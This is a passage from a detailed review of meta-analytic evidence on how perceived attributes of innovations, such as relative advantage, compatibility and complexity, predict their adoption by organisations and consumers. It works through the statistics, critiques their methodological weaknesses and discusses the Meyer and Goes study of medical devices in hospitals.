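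That still leaves a difference of 0.14, which differences between the samples could explain. A person can try an internet bank in an evening and then drop it. A firm that wants to test an enterprise system has to load its data, train staff and perhaps change how it takes orders, so even a trial is a serious commitment. Managers may therefore care little that a trial is available.

The consumer data don't fit this, though it sounds plausible. The 2011 meta-analysis that Vagnani and Volpe quote found a correlation of just 0.03 for trialability among consumers, who should find trials easiest.

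Vagnani and Volpe point instead to three of their studies in which higher trialability went with significantly *less* adoption. One concerned precision agriculture, in which farmers use sensors and satellite positioning to treat each part of a field differently. Its researchers suggested that farmers who had not adopted the technology overestimated how easy it was to try, while adopters knew from experience that it was harder and rated its trialability lower. If so, the negative correlation comes from measuring perceptions after farmers had decided whether to adopt, and it is not evidence against offering trials.

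Their second explanation is that managers who expect an innovation to be hard to try investigate it more thoroughly, which makes them more likely to adopt it, but they offer no direct evidence for this. Their third, taken from Banerjee, Wei and Ma, is that actually experimenting with an innovation matters more than believing one could, and most questionnaires ask only about the belief.

Whichever explanation is right, respondents in a typical survey all face much the same trial terms. Their ratings differ because some know more about the terms or have more time and equipment for a test. So neither 0.32 nor 0.10 estimates how many more people would adopt a product if its maker added a free trial.

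### The three leading attributes together

The averages in the table can't simply be added up, because people who see an advantage in an innovation also tend to find it compatible and easy. Vagnani and Volpe report how closely the ratings go together, after correction for unreliability:

| | Relative advantage | Compatibility | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | 0.47 | | |
| Complexity | −0.37 | −0.35 | |
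| Adoption | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.33 |

These six numbers are enough to work out a regression of adoption on all three attributes. The calculation that follows is not in their paper. With every score in standard deviations, the weights for relative advantage (*a*), compatibility (*b*) and complexity (*c*) must satisfy three equations:

*a* + 0.47*b* − 0.37*c* = 0.39

0.47*a* + *b* − 0.35*c* = 0.36

−0.37*a* − 0.35*b* + *c* = −0.33

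The solution is *a* = 0.24, *b* = 0.19 and *c* = −0.18. For example, if two managers rate compatibility and complexity equally but one rates relative advantage a standard deviation higher, that manager's predicted adoption is 0.24 standard deviations higher.

To find the share of variance explained, multiply each weight by that attribute's own correlation with adoption and add the results:

0.24 × 0.39 + 0.19 × 0.36 + 0.18 × 0.33 = 0.22

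The three attributes together explain about 22 percent of the variance in adoption. Their individual shares of 15, 13 and 11 percent sum to 39 percent, but nearly half of that is double counting because the attributes overlap.

The attributes as measured explain less than 22 percent, because that figure assumes perfectly reliable measures. With the uncorrected correlations, the weights are 0.22, 0.17 and −0.16, and the share explained is 17 percent. Vagnani and Volpe report coefficients of 0.21, 0.17 and −0.15 for the three attributes. These are slightly smaller than the corrected weights, very close to the uncorrected ones, and rank the attributes in the same order. Their model starts from covariances, so an exact match would be surprising.

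Adding the other two attributes to the equation raises the share explained only from 22 to 23 percent. Observability has a weight of 0.13 and trialability has a weight of −0.10. The negative weight arises because trialability correlates at 0.42 with observability but hardly at all with adoption. It does not mean that trials discourage adoption.

This is far below the 49 to 87 percent that Rogers cited, but his figure was for differences between innovations, so both could be correct.

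The calculation combines six correlations from different sets of studies, which weakens it because no single group of managers produced the whole matrix. The correlation between relative advantage and adoption comes from 153 studies, but the one between compatibility and complexity comes from only 26. The weights are also so close that small changes in the correlations could alter their order. They are better evidence that all three attributes carry some separate information than that one matters more than another.

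The best weighted sum of the three attribute ratings correlates with adoption at only 0.47, the square root of 0.22. Vagnani and Volpe also report a path of 0.92 from the three attributes combined to adoption, which could be mistaken for nearly perfect prediction by the ratings. That path starts from an unobserved factor that the model assumes lies behind the ratings. Vagnani and colleagues put the same path at 0.66 with nearly the same data, so it also seems to depend heavily on how the analyst sets up the model.

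### How attitude, norms and control carry the effect

The 2014 and 2017 meta-analyses both use the theory of planned behaviour to link people's judgements of an innovation to its adoption, since a manager may agree that a program is useful and still not want it. The psychologist Icek Ajzen developed the theory to explain what people do using three factors: their attitude towards doing it, the social norm (whether they think people who matter to them want them to do it) and perceived behavioural control (whether they believe they have the skills and resources to do it).

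Attitude, norms and control all correlate positively with adoption. Vagnani and Volpe found corrected correlations of 0.54 for attitude, 0.38 for norms and 0.40 for control. Weigel and colleagues found uncorrected correlations of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.41, though their figure for control comes from only two studies.

Vagnani and Volpe then asked whether the attributes affect adoption through these three. A clear advantage would make managers like an innovation and therefore adopt it. Complexity would make them doubt that they could handle it. To explain the link with norms, they suggest that managers who like an innovation overestimate how many other people agree with them, which psychologists call false consensus.

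Their first test is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two things go together among people who are alike on a third. Relative advantage correlates at 0.39 with adoption and 0.50 with attitude, and attitude correlates at 0.54 with adoption. So among managers with the same attitude:

(0.39 − 0.50 × 0.54) / √[(1 − 0.50²)(1 − 0.54²)] = 0.12 / 0.73 = 0.16

The correlation for relative advantage falls from 0.39 to 0.16, for compatibility from 0.36 to 0.15, and for complexity from −0.33 to −0.14. Holding norms constant reduces the correlations much less, to 0.29 for relative advantage. Holding control constant brings the correlation for complexity to −0.19. The meta-analysis concludes that the three preferences mediate part, but not all, of the attributes' effect.

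The pattern fits that account, but it also fits others. Attitude questions ask, for instance, whether adopting the technology would be good or wise for the firm, and a manager who has just said that it would save money and win customers has almost answered already. Vagnani and Volpe left out studies that measured attitude as a list of expected benefits, which reduces this overlap in meaning but doesn't remove it. Managers who have already adopted the technology may also adjust both their attitude and their rating of its advantages to match. Vagnani and Volpe write that the mediation analysis makes the correlational nature of their data less of a limitation, but it doesn't, because it assumes the order of cause and effect that it would need to show.

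The full model, which combines all the paths, fits poorly. Researchers commonly judge the fit of such models by two statistics. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures how far the model's implied correlations are from the observed ones, and should be below about 0.08. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which no variables are related, and should be above about 0.90.

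| Model | RMSEA | CFI |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes act only through attitude, norms and control | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Attributes also act directly | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Conventional standard | below 0.08 | above 0.90 |

Both models fall far short of both standards, and adding direct effects doesn't help. The coefficients are also inconsistent. In a single linear model, an attribute's direct and indirect effects should sum to its total effect. For compatibility, the paper reports a direct effect of 0.05 and an indirect effect of 0.20, which sum to 0.25, but the coefficient is only 0.17 when the model leaves out the preferences. The figures may come from different versions of the model. The mismatch makes them unsuitable for calculating what percentage of an attribute's effect operates through attitude.

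The poor fit also matters for Vagnani and Volpe's suggestion that adding relative advantage is worthwhile even if it makes an innovation moderately more complex. They base this on the coefficients for managers' preferences, which are 0.58 for relative advantage and −0.27 for complexity. But those are effects per standard deviation of opinion, so a designer also has to know how far a new feature would move each opinion. An extra report that few customers need might barely raise the perceived advantage while making every screen harder to read.

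A more solid result is that perceived control correlated more strongly with adoption in samples made up largely of top managers (0.43) than in samples with more junior managers (0.30). Someone with authority over budgets and staff can act on the belief that a project is feasible. The correlations for attitude and norms showed no reliable difference by rank, and none of the three correlations varied with the size of the organisation.

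### Early and late adopters

The theory suggests that the attributes matter differently as an innovation spreads, partly because early adopters have few other users to copy and late adopters can buy training and support that didn't exist at the start. Vagnani and colleagues tested part of this idea. They predicted that attitude would matter more to early adopters, who see a chance to get ahead of competitors, and that norms and control would matter more to late adopters, who worry about pressure and risk. They also included the organisation's resources, such as knowledge and skills, which they expected to matter most early on.

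The meta-analysis used each study's year of data collection as a proxy for the stage of the life cycle, and controlled for the type of technology and the continent. Only the correlation between perceived control and adoption changed significantly. It rose by about 0.023 a year, or 0.23 over a decade, in the predicted direction. The results for attitude, norms and resources showed no clear trend.

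This evidence is weak. The regression for control had eight predictors and at most 25 correlations, so a few unusual studies could have produced the trend. The calendar year is also a rough measure of an innovation's age. A 2015 survey about a technology launched in 2014 counts as late, although everyone who had adopted it by then was an early adopter.

Vagnani and colleagues tested the effect of the life cycle only on the links from preferences and resources to adoption. They did not test whether the importance of relative advantage, compatibility or complexity changes over time. The designer of a new method therefore can't use their paper to predict whether its first users will be more tolerant of complexity than later ones.

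The meta-analysis left out trialability and observability, partly because the version of the theory of planned behaviour it used does not include them and partly because earlier research had not found stable effects. It left out observability even though the previous meta-analysis had found a correlation of 0.30 for it across 22 studies.

Resources themselves predicted adoption, with a corrected correlation of 0.40, about as high as that for relative advantage. They were also correlated with the attributes. Among organisations with similar resources, the correlations with adoption weakened from 0.36 to 0.23 for compatibility and from −0.32 to −0.19 for complexity. An innovation may look incompatible or complex to a firm because the firm lacks the people to install it. In that case, the supplier might increase adoption more by providing an engineer for a week than by redesigning the product.

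Vagnani and colleagues translate their results into probabilities that are easy to misread. They say that innovations with superior attributes have a 68 percent chance of adoption and those with inferior attributes 32 percent. They get these figures by adding half the correlation, which is about 0.36, to 50 percent or subtracting it. This assumes that half of all cases end in adoption. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.36 means that 62 percent of cases above the median on an attribute are also above the median on adoption. Neither the 68 nor the 62 percent figure measures how much a better design would increase adoption.

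### What a larger model adds on compatibility and cost

The largest collection of correlations comes from research on a different model, the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT), which combines several earlier theories, including the technology acceptance model. Two of its four main predictors correspond roughly to attributes of the innovation. Performance expectancy (how much the technology would help) resembles relative advantage, and effort expectancy (how easy it would be to use) is the opposite of complexity. The other two are social influence and facilitating conditions (the technical and organisational support available to users), so compatibility is not one of the four.

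Blut, Chong and colleagues, in *Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)*, pooled results from 1,935 samples with 737,112 users in 77 countries. They also collected results for variables that researchers had added to UTAUT, and proposed a revised version that includes four of them: compatibility, cost, the user's education and personal innovativeness. The correlations below are corrected for unreliability.

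| Predictor | Correlation with intention | Samples | 80% credibility interval | Correlation with use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | 0.64 | 907 | 0.39 to 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Effort expectancy | 0.51 | 781 | 0.24 to 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Compatibility | 0.66 | 82 | 0.55 to 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Cost | −0.12 | 80 | −0.53 to 0.29 | |

Compatibility predicts adoption as well as performance expectancy does, which is the strongest evidence for it in any of these meta-analyses, so a model that leaves it out may miss something important. The separate correlations can't show how much compatibility adds, because people who find a tool compatible also tend to find it useful. In the organisational data, ratings of compatibility and usefulness correlated at 0.47, and each still contributed to the prediction when both were in the equation.

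The narrow interval for compatibility also calls for caution, for three reasons. First, Blut and colleagues removed outlying results before averaging. Second, the compatibility samples have about 1,000 people each, compared with about 450 for performance expectancy. A few very large surveys probably dominate the average, and if their results were similar, the interval would be narrow whatever the smaller studies found. Third, the data on compatibility come only from researchers who chose to add it to the standard model, and these make up roughly 4 percent of the samples.

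These correlations with intention are all much higher than those with adoption by organisations. This may be partly because intention is easier to predict than behaviour, as the last column suggests.

Cost has a weak average correlation with intention (−0.12), but the interval is so wide that the average describes few real settings. Among employees the interval runs from −0.83 to −0.10, which puts their average near −0.47, so at work cost may matter as much as ease of use. Employees seldom pay for workplace software themselves, so some of them may have been thinking of their employer's budget or the time it would take them to switch.

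## Stated intention, self-report and actual adoption

Researchers often ask people whether they intend to adopt an innovation, because waiting to see who adopts it can take months. Intentions are a good substitute for adoption data only if people carry them out and the same attributes predict both intention and adoption. A developer may plan to add a security scanner to her project, then drop the plan when the setup takes two days. A survey of intentions would count her as a likely adopter and could miss the effect of setup time on her decision.

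### How well intentions predict behaviour

Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, pooled 185 tests of Ajzen's theory across many kinds of behaviour. In 48 of these tests, intention correlated with behaviour at 0.47, accounting for 22 percent of the variance in behaviour. They included only measures of behaviour that researchers took after asking about intention. A report of behaviour collected at the same time as intention describes what people had already done.

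If an attribute correlates with intention at 0.40 and affects behaviour only by changing intention, its correlation with behaviour should be about 0.19. This is 0.40 multiplied by 0.47, the correlation between intention and behaviour. The 0.47 comes from many kinds of behaviour, so it is only a rough guide for technology, but it suggests roughly halving a correlation with intention before using it to forecast adoption.

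The wording of the question matters too. Some researchers ask what people want to do, others what they intend or expect to do. Attitude, norms and perceived control explained 54 percent of the variance in what people wanted, but only 32 percent for intentions and 34 percent for expectations. When combined with perceived control, however, wants explained only 22 percent of the variance in behaviour, compared with 33 percent for intentions and 29 percent for expectations. Only three tests of behaviour used wants, so that comparison is uncertain. Still, if a survey asks developers whether they would like a tool, their answers may correlate strongly with attitude, norms and perceived control but predict adoption poorly.

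### Two meta-analyses that disagree about complexity

Chauhan, Gupta and colleagues (2019) separated intention to use from adoption in *Intention to use and Adoption of IT Innovations in Organizations*. They pooled 30 papers on organisations, some of which contained several studies. The number of studies behind each correlation is in parentheses.

| Attribute | Correlation with intention | Correlation with adoption |
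|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | 0.312 (5) | 0.463 (16) |
| Compatibility | 0.368 (9) | 0.378 (29) |
| Complexity | −0.315 (7) | 0.018 (18) |
| Trialability | too few studies | 0.258 (6) |

All of these correlations are statistically significant except the one between complexity and adoption. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that organisations have come to accept complexity as a normal part of business technology. They concede that it may be far-fetched to conclude that attitudes have changed lastingly, but still advise suppliers that they no longer need to make an extra effort to simplify their products.

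Arts, Frambach and Bijmolt (2011), in *Generalizations on consumer innovation adoption*, found almost the reverse among consumers. Consumers had stronger intentions to adopt innovations that were more complex, matched their needs better and involved less uncertainty, but the innovations they actually adopted were less complex and had higher relative advantage. These results suggest that complexity attracts consumers at first and puts them off later, whereas in the organisational data it puts people off at first and then stops mattering.

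Arts and colleagues based their predictions on construal level theory, which holds that people tend to think about a distant event in abstract terms, such as why they would want it, and about a near one in concrete terms, such as how they would manage it. For example, someone who might buy a camera next year thinks about the pictures it could take, and may take its many controls as a sign that it is powerful. In the shop, the same person thinks about having to learn those controls.

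This account explains the effect of complexity well, but relative advantage is harder for it to explain. An innovation's advantage is a reason for wanting it, so the simplest version of the theory implies that advantage should matter most while the decision is still far off. Arts and colleagues instead found that it stood out at the stage of actual adoption.

Alexander (2008), a doctoral dissertation, tested a related idea in three field studies of shoppers. People formed fewer long-term intentions to buy really new products than improved versions of familiar ones. They also followed through on those intentions less often, and the gap in follow-through grew with time. This supports the claim that distance distorts intentions, although really new products differ from improved ones in more than complexity.

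### Testing the possible explanations

Vagnani and Volpe also studied organisations and found an average correlation of −0.28 between complexity and adoption, from 90 correlations instead of 18. Complexity evidently matters to managers in general. This counts against the simplest explanation for the disagreement, which is that consumers have to learn to use what they buy, while a manager can approve a difficult system that other people will operate.

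The small number of studies better explains the result on relative advantage. Its correlation appears to rise from 0.31 for intention to 0.46 for adoption, but only five studies measured intention, and one of them supplied 720 of the 1,275 respondents. Chauhan and colleagues describe their method as a random-effects average, which gives studies more equal weights when their results vary widely. However, their printed figure of 0.312 matches an average weighted by sample size alone. Applying their random-effects formula to the correlations in their appendix gives 0.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.56. Since 0.46 is well inside that range, the rise could easily be due to chance.

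The two columns also cover different sets of organisations. Four of the studies, with 562 respondents in total, measured both intention and adoption, which allows a fairer comparison. The averages below, weighted by sample size, are not in the paper.

| Attribute | Studies with both outcomes | Correlation with intention | Correlation with adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | 1 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
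| Compatibility | 4 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Complexity | 4 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Trialability | 2 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Observability | 1 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Relative advantage now correlates more weakly with adoption than with intention, and the correlation for complexity is still negative. The four studies contain 12 pairs of correlations, each with one for intention and one for adoption, and the correlation with adoption is weaker in 11 of them. Four studies are not many, but we would expect this result if attributes shape intentions and people carry out only some of their intentions.

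The 18 correlations between complexity and adoption average 0.018, but only three are within 0.1 of zero. Twelve are negative, down to −0.33, and six are positive, up to 0.56, so they nearly cancel out in the average. If organisations had become indifferent to complexity, most of the correlations would be close to zero.

Some of the positive correlations for complexity may be scoring errors. When a study measured ease of use instead of complexity, a meta-analyst has to reverse the sign. In four of the six studies with positive correlations, the correlation for complexity is within 0.04 of the one for compatibility, which is about what an unreversed ease-of-use scale would give. Chauhan and colleagues cite Azmi and colleagues' 2016 study of small firms' tax software as evidence that complexity reduces adoption, but they list the study's correlation as +0.283 in their appendix.

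Reversing the signs of all six positive correlations would change the average from 0.018 to about −0.26, close to the −0.28 in the two larger meta-analyses. But reversing every positive correlation is bound to produce a negative average, so −0.26 isn't a proper estimate. Some of the six may also be correct as reported, since a firm that has installed a system may know its difficulties better than one that has only seen a demonstration. The original questionnaires would show which signs, if any, are wrong, but until someone checks them, the 0.018 average is a poor reason to stop simplifying products.

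Other evidence on intentions conflicts with the consumer result. All seven organisational studies of complexity and intention found a negative correlation. Blut and colleagues, using a much larger collection of studies, also found that ease of use was associated with stronger intentions. *Drivers of Consumer Adoption of e-Commerce* (Zerbini, Bijmolt and colleagues, 2022) pooled 266 studies of online shopping and found that convenience, meaning the time and effort a shopper saves, was among the strongest drivers. Complexity may attract consumers to some new products because it suggests extra features, but this is unlikely to apply to most technology.

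The two surprising results are that complexity was positively linked to consumers' intentions and was not linked to organisations' adoption. Both conflict with larger bodies of data. The most plausible reading is that complexity modestly discourages both intention and adoption.

### Answers from the same questionnaire

Even a correlation with adoption may partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires. Some respondents agree with almost any statement, and others give high marks to everything about a product they like. If the same person rates an innovation and reports whether they have adopted it, these habits affect both answers and create a correlation between them. Researchers call this common method variance.

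A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a habit of agreeing accounts for a share *m* of the variance in both scores, and the true correlation between the underlying opinions is ρ. The survey will then find:

*r* = (1 − *m*) × ρ + *m*

If *m* is 0.2, a true correlation of 0.30 appears as 0.44, and two unrelated opinions correlate at 0.20. For complexity, the same habit weakens the correlation, because people who agree with everything say both that the tool is hard to use and that they plan to adopt it. A true correlation of −0.30 would shrink to −0.04. A general liking for the product would instead exaggerate the correlation, because people who like it rate it as less complex and more worth adopting.

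Vagnani and Volpe provide some evidence of this bias in research on innovations. Attitude correlated with adoption at 0.61 (37 percent of variance explained) when studies measured both with the same response format, such as a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and at 0.46 (21 percent) when the formats differed. Studies with different formats may also differ in other ways, such as using a yes-or-no question for adoption. The result concerns attitude, not the five attributes, so it doesn't justify subtracting 0.15 from the correlation for relative advantage or complexity.

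Independent measures of behaviour reduce the problem more than changing the format does. In Armitage and Conner's meta-analysis, intention and perceived control explained 31 percent of the variance in self-reported behaviour (44 tests), but only 20 percent in behaviour measured by observers or from records (19 tests; the abstract gives 21 percent). The two sets of tests covered different behaviours, so the measurement method may not explain the whole gap.

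Hessing, Elffers and Weigel's study of tax evasion, which Armitage and Conner describe, avoids that difficulty because it measured the same behaviour through both self-reports and official documents. Attitudes and social norms correlated with self-reported evasion but not with documented evasion, although the researchers had gone to considerable lengths to keep respondents anonymous.

A developer may claim to use a security scanner when she doesn't, because she knows she should, or she may misremember how often she runs it. The tool's logs would show whether and how often she used it, but most research on technology acceptance doesn't use logs. Yousafzai, Foxall and Pallister (2007), in *Technology acceptance*, found that research on the technology acceptance model had concentrated on intention and its effect on self-reported use, and they questioned whether researchers should rely on these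 measures.

*Does the technology acceptance model predict actual use?* (Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 79 studies that had measured use, by self-report or objectively. Intention was likely to correlate with actual use, but perceived usefulness and ease of use were less likely to. The review counted results instead of averaging correlations, so it does not show how weak the links were, and small studies may have missed real ones. Even so, the finding about usefulness and ease of use is the one that matters for design, because a designer can change how useful and easy a tool is but can change people's intentions only through things like these.

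### Ratings made after adoption

Most researchers collect ratings of an innovation's attributes after people have adopted it, when adoption may already have changed the ratings. Logs of use do not help in that case.

Suppose a manager draws lots to decide which half of 200 developers will get a new tool. Before anyone uses it, the two halves rate its ease of use equally. After three months of practice, the users rate it higher than the others do by half a standard deviation. With groups of equal size, a difference of *d* standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of:

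*r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4) = 0.5 / √4.25 = 0.24

A survey at that point would find a correlation of 0.24 between ease of use and adoption, or −0.24 for complexity. That is nearly as strong as the average in the meta-analyses, even though ease of use had no influence on who adopted the tool.

This can also happen in ways other than practice. People who have spent money on a system may talk up its advantages to justify the purchase. People who found it too hard may have stopped using it, leaving a group of satisfied users. The error can also be in the opposite direction, when users discover problems that a demonstration had hidden. A survey taken at a single time cannot separate these effects from the attributes' influence on the decision to adopt.

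The correlations for relative advantage in the organisational studies give some reason to suspect such an error. If perceived advantage influenced adoption only through intention, it could not correlate more strongly with adoption than with intention, even if every organisation did exactly what it planned. Yet its average correlation is 0.46 with adoption and only 0.39 with intention (0.31 in Chauhan and colleagues' calculation). The difference could be due to chance, but it could also arise because organisations rate a system more highly once they have it.

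Asking about intention avoids part of the problem, because people who have not yet adopted a tool cannot have learned to like it by using it. But earlier experience can distort the results even when a study records perceptions before adoption. A developer who has used a similar tool for years may rate the new one as easy and also be more likely to adopt it, because using such tools is already a habit. Armitage and Conner note that past behaviour predicts future behaviour even after allowing for intention and perceived control. A forward-looking study should therefore also record what people did before it began.

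### Studies that nobody published

Journals prefer to publish significant results, and this publication bias can make an average correlation look stronger than it is. Meta-analysts often try to dismiss this worry by reporting a fail-safe number, which is how many unpublished studies that found no effect it would take to make the combined result nonsignificant.

The calculation starts with each study's *Z* score, the number of standard errors by which its result differs from zero. For *k* published studies, the classic formula is:

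fail-safe number = (sum of the *Z* scores)² / 2.71 − *k*

By a common rule, the combined result is safe if the fail-safe number exceeds 5*k* + 10, where *k* is the number of studies. Chauhan and colleagues report numbers far above this threshold. For compatibility and adoption, the fail-safe number is 5,064 from 29 studies, against a threshold of 155. For relative advantage and adoption, it is 2,361, against a threshold of 90. It seems unlikely that thousands of unpublished studies of compatibility exist.

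But the formula assumes that the missing studies average exactly zero. If journals choose results by their direction and significance, the studies they reject will lean slightly the other way. Suppose an attribute has no effect on adoption, researchers carry out 400 studies, and journals publish only the 5 percent that happen to find a significant positive correlation. The 20 published studies would have an average *Z* of about 2.06. Their fail-safe number would be:

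(20 × 2.06)² / 2.71 − 20 ≈ 606

This is far above the threshold of 110, and well above the 380 studies that are actually missing. A meta-analyst would call the finding robust even though the true effect is zero. The 380 unpublished studies are enough to cancel the finding because their average *Z* is slightly negative (about −0.11).

The correlations for relative advantage and compatibility are probably too consistent for publication bias alone to have produced them. Publication bias could still have inflated them, and the fail-safe number does not show by how much, because it concerns significance rather than size. A true correlation of 0.20 inflated to 0.40 would still produce a very large fail-safe number. The fail-safe number also does not account for errors that the published studies share, such as asking people about an innovation after they have adopted it.

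Published papers can also omit results, as happened in the 1982 review, and a count of unpublished studies does not cover these omissions. Chauhan and colleagues read 165 papers in full and kept 30. Each paper had to measure the effect of at least one attribute, state its sample size and report a correlation or a statistic they could convert into one. They had already excluded all experimental papers, although an experiment that changes an attribute and then records adoption avoids the problem of ratings made after the decision.

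## Studies that rate attributes independently or change them

Most of the evidence so far consists of adopters' own opinions of innovations. Researchers can avoid some of its problems by having someone else rate the attributes, and more of them by changing an attribute and recording who then adopts. But the results help a designer only if attributes have roughly the same effect in different places, and two political scientists argued in 1976 that we should not expect this.

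### The objection that attributes have no general effect

In *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Innovation*, Downs and Mohr (1976) identified four sources of instability in findings on innovation in organisations and made seven recommendations for research.

Their argument starts from the claim that most attributes depend on the adopter as well as the innovation. A scanner at the same list price, for example, is a routine expense for a large teaching hospital but could use up a small hospital's equipment budget for the year. Compatibility always depends on the adopter.

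Adopters also differ in how much an attribute matters to them. A rich hospital may hardly consider cost, so even a perfect measure of cost would predict little about what it buys.

If both claims are true, a study's result depends on which organisations the researchers sampled. Two careful studies could find different effects of cost without either being wrong, and their average might not describe either group of organisations. Downs and Mohr thought the same reasoning applied to organisations. A hospital that quickly buys imaging machines may be slow to buy surgical lasers, so calling it "innovative" doesn't help much in predicting its next decision.

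The first claim barely weakens questionnaire studies, because each respondent rates cost or compatibility from their own position. It is a more serious problem when researchers give an innovation one rating and apply it to every adopter. The second claim affects both kinds of study, and the pooled correlations only partly rebut it. In both large meta-analyses, the average correlations for relative advantage, compatibility and complexity have the expected signs. If the effects depended entirely on the setting, they would tend to cancel out. But the correlations vary widely in size, so a designer can predict the direction of an effect much better than its strength.

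As a remedy, Downs and Mohr proposed redefining a case as one organisation's decision about one innovation. Researchers can then measure some attributes once for each innovation and others separately for each pairing of organisation and innovation.

### Twelve medical devices in 25 hospitals

Meyer and Goes (1988), in *Organizational Assimilation of Innovations*, used this design to study 12 medical devices in 25 American hospitals, for a total of 300 cases. The devices included CT scanners, ultrasound machines, surgical lasers and fetal monitors. All were at an early stage of diffusion and too costly and complex for a doctor to adopt alone. The sample included every private non-profit hospital in a planning area that covered a large Midwestern city and the surrounding countryside.

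The research team interviewed doctors, administrators, board members and nurses between 1976 and 1980 and worked out how far each hospital had got with each device by March 1981. They scored this progress, which they call assimilation, on a nine-step scale. At step 1, people in the hospital know the device exists. At step 4, someone has formally proposed buying it, and at step 7 the hospital has bought it and is trying it out. At step 9, the hospital has expanded, upgraded or replaced it.

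Seven medical-school faculty members rated each device for risk and for the skill it required. They also rated its observability by what has to move when a hospital uses it, from only a blood sample (lowest) to patients from other hospitals (highest).

Meyer and Goes calculated compatibility from the specialties of each hospital's doctors in 1976, so it did not depend on anyone's opinion of the device:

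compatibility = 3 × (doctors who would use the device) + 2 × (doctors who regularly refer patients to them) + (doctors who would benefit occasionally)

A hospital with four users, ten regular referrers and six occasional beneficiaries would score 12 + 20 + 6 = 38.

The ratings and the outcome came from different sources, so common method variance could not explain a correlation between them. Meyer and Goes then added the predictors to a regression one group at a time.

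| Group of predictors | Variance in assimilation it added |
|---|---|
| Hospital's surroundings (urbanisation, income growth, patients on federal insurance) | 4% |
| Hospital (size, range of services, market strategy) | 6% |
| Leaders and staff (chief executive's tenure and education, age of doctors) | 1% |
| Device (risk, skill required, observability) | 37% |
| Pairing of device and hospital (compatibility, chief executive's support, two interactions) | 11% |
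| Total | 59% |

The device's attributes explained more than three times as much variance as those of the hospital, its surroundings and its leaders combined. Hospitals made more progress with devices that were visible, carried little risk and took little skill to use.

The last group of predictors tests Downs and Mohr's point that a device's effect depends on the hospital. Compatibility (weight 0.15) and the chief executive's support (0.28) both predicted assimilation. The skill a device required mattered more in hospitals whose doctors had trained longer ago. The combination of device and hospital therefore matters, but the general ratings of the devices predicted assimilation much better. This counts against a strong version of Downs and Mohr's objection, although the 25 hospitals had the same regulators and similar labour markets, so they had less room to differ.

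The regression probably understates the importance of compatibility. The compatibility index counts doctors, so large hospitals score highly for almost every device. Compatibility therefore overlaps with hospital size, and the regression had already attributed that shared variance to the hospital.

Meyer and Goes also used the more traditional method of counting how many of the devices each hospital had adopted. The same characteristics of hospitals, surroundings and leaders explained 74 percent of the variance in these counts, compared with 11 percent in the earlier analysis. Both figures can be right because counting adoptions removes the differences between devices and leaves only those between hospitals. Dividing 0.11 by 0.74 suggests that differences between hospitals made up about 15 percent of the total variance, though this is approximate because the count used a yes-or-no measure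 of adoption. The 74 percent figure is useful to a salesperson deciding which hospitals to visit, but not to someone designing a device.

The 37 percent is also less certain than it would be with 300 independent cases. Each device has the same ratings in every hospital, so the study has only 12 separate observations of a device's attributes. Hospital characteristics explain 11 percent of the variance, which leaves at most 89 percent for differences between devices. The correlation between the devices' ratings and their average assimilation is therefore at least √(0.37 / 0.89), or 0.64. With 12 devices, a correlation of 0.64 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.9. The attributes probably did predict assimilation, but it is unclear how strongly they would predict it for other devices.

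The study also does not show which attribute was responsible. Risk, skill and observability were correlated, so Meyer and Goes merged them into one scale. Diagnostic machines such as ultrasound tended to be visible, safe and easy to operate, so the scale may partly reflect another difference between diagnostic and surgical equipment, such as how much income each produces. Meyer and Goes did not measure price or overall relative advantage.

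Independent raters can also judge an innovation too late, after some organizations have already adopted it. The faculty members rated risk by how far the medical profession accepted each device as safe and effective in 1978, but in 75 of the 300 cases the hospital had bought the equipment before the interviews began. Doctors may well have come to accept a device as safe because many hospitals were using it.

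CT scanners show how an innovation's attributes can change while the innovation stays the same. State regulators feared unnecessary purchases and announced that only six of the 25 hospitals could buy a scanner. Scanners then became a symbol of a modern hospital. Decision makers raised their revenue forecasts, some opponents became sponsors, and within four years 14 hospitals had bought one. The scanner's relative advantage had increased because it now brought more prestige, which a single expert rating would have missed. But there was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many hospitals would have bought scanners without the limit.

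*The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations* applies Rogers's attributes to 27 criminal justice policies in the American states between 1973 and 2002. A policy's relative advantage, complexity and compatibility with past practice all helped to predict whether states adopted it. The paper covers more than twice as many innovations as the hospital study.

### Predicting adoption and causing it

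None of these studies shows what would happen if someone changed an attribute. For example, the chief executive's support had the largest weight of the pairing predictors, but Meyer and Goes measured it from interviews about how each decision had gone. A chief executive may support a device because the doctors have already won the argument for it. Support would then predict adoption without causing it, and a supplier who won over chief executives might not increase its sales.

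A randomised experiment avoids this by assigning the changed version of an innovation at random. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a difference in adoption beyond what chance would produce must come from the change.

*A Review of Determinants of Behavior and their Efficacy* (Albarracin, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa) compares how well different determinants predict behaviour with how well interventions targeting them change it. It draws on 145 papers, many about health and environmental behaviour such as vaccination, condom use and recycling. Many of the interventions had been tested in randomised trials.

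They converted all the results to odds ratios. The odds of a behaviour are the probability that people do it divided by the probability that they do not, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. The last column below shows how many people would act after an intervention if 30 percent would have acted without it.

| Determinant | Odds ratio for natural differences | Odds ratio for interventions | Share acting after intervention |
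|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 2.12 | 1.16 | 33% |
| Beliefs | 1.88 | 1.38 | 37% |
| Emotions | 4.78 | 1.49 | 39% |
| Attitude towards the behaviour | 3.91 | 1.69 | 42% |
| What other people do | 3.07 | 2.20 | 49% |
| Skills for the behaviour | 3.31 | 2.36 | 50% |
| Habits | 12.37 | 2.67 | 53% |
| Access to resources or opportunities | 1.95 | 2.99 | 56% |

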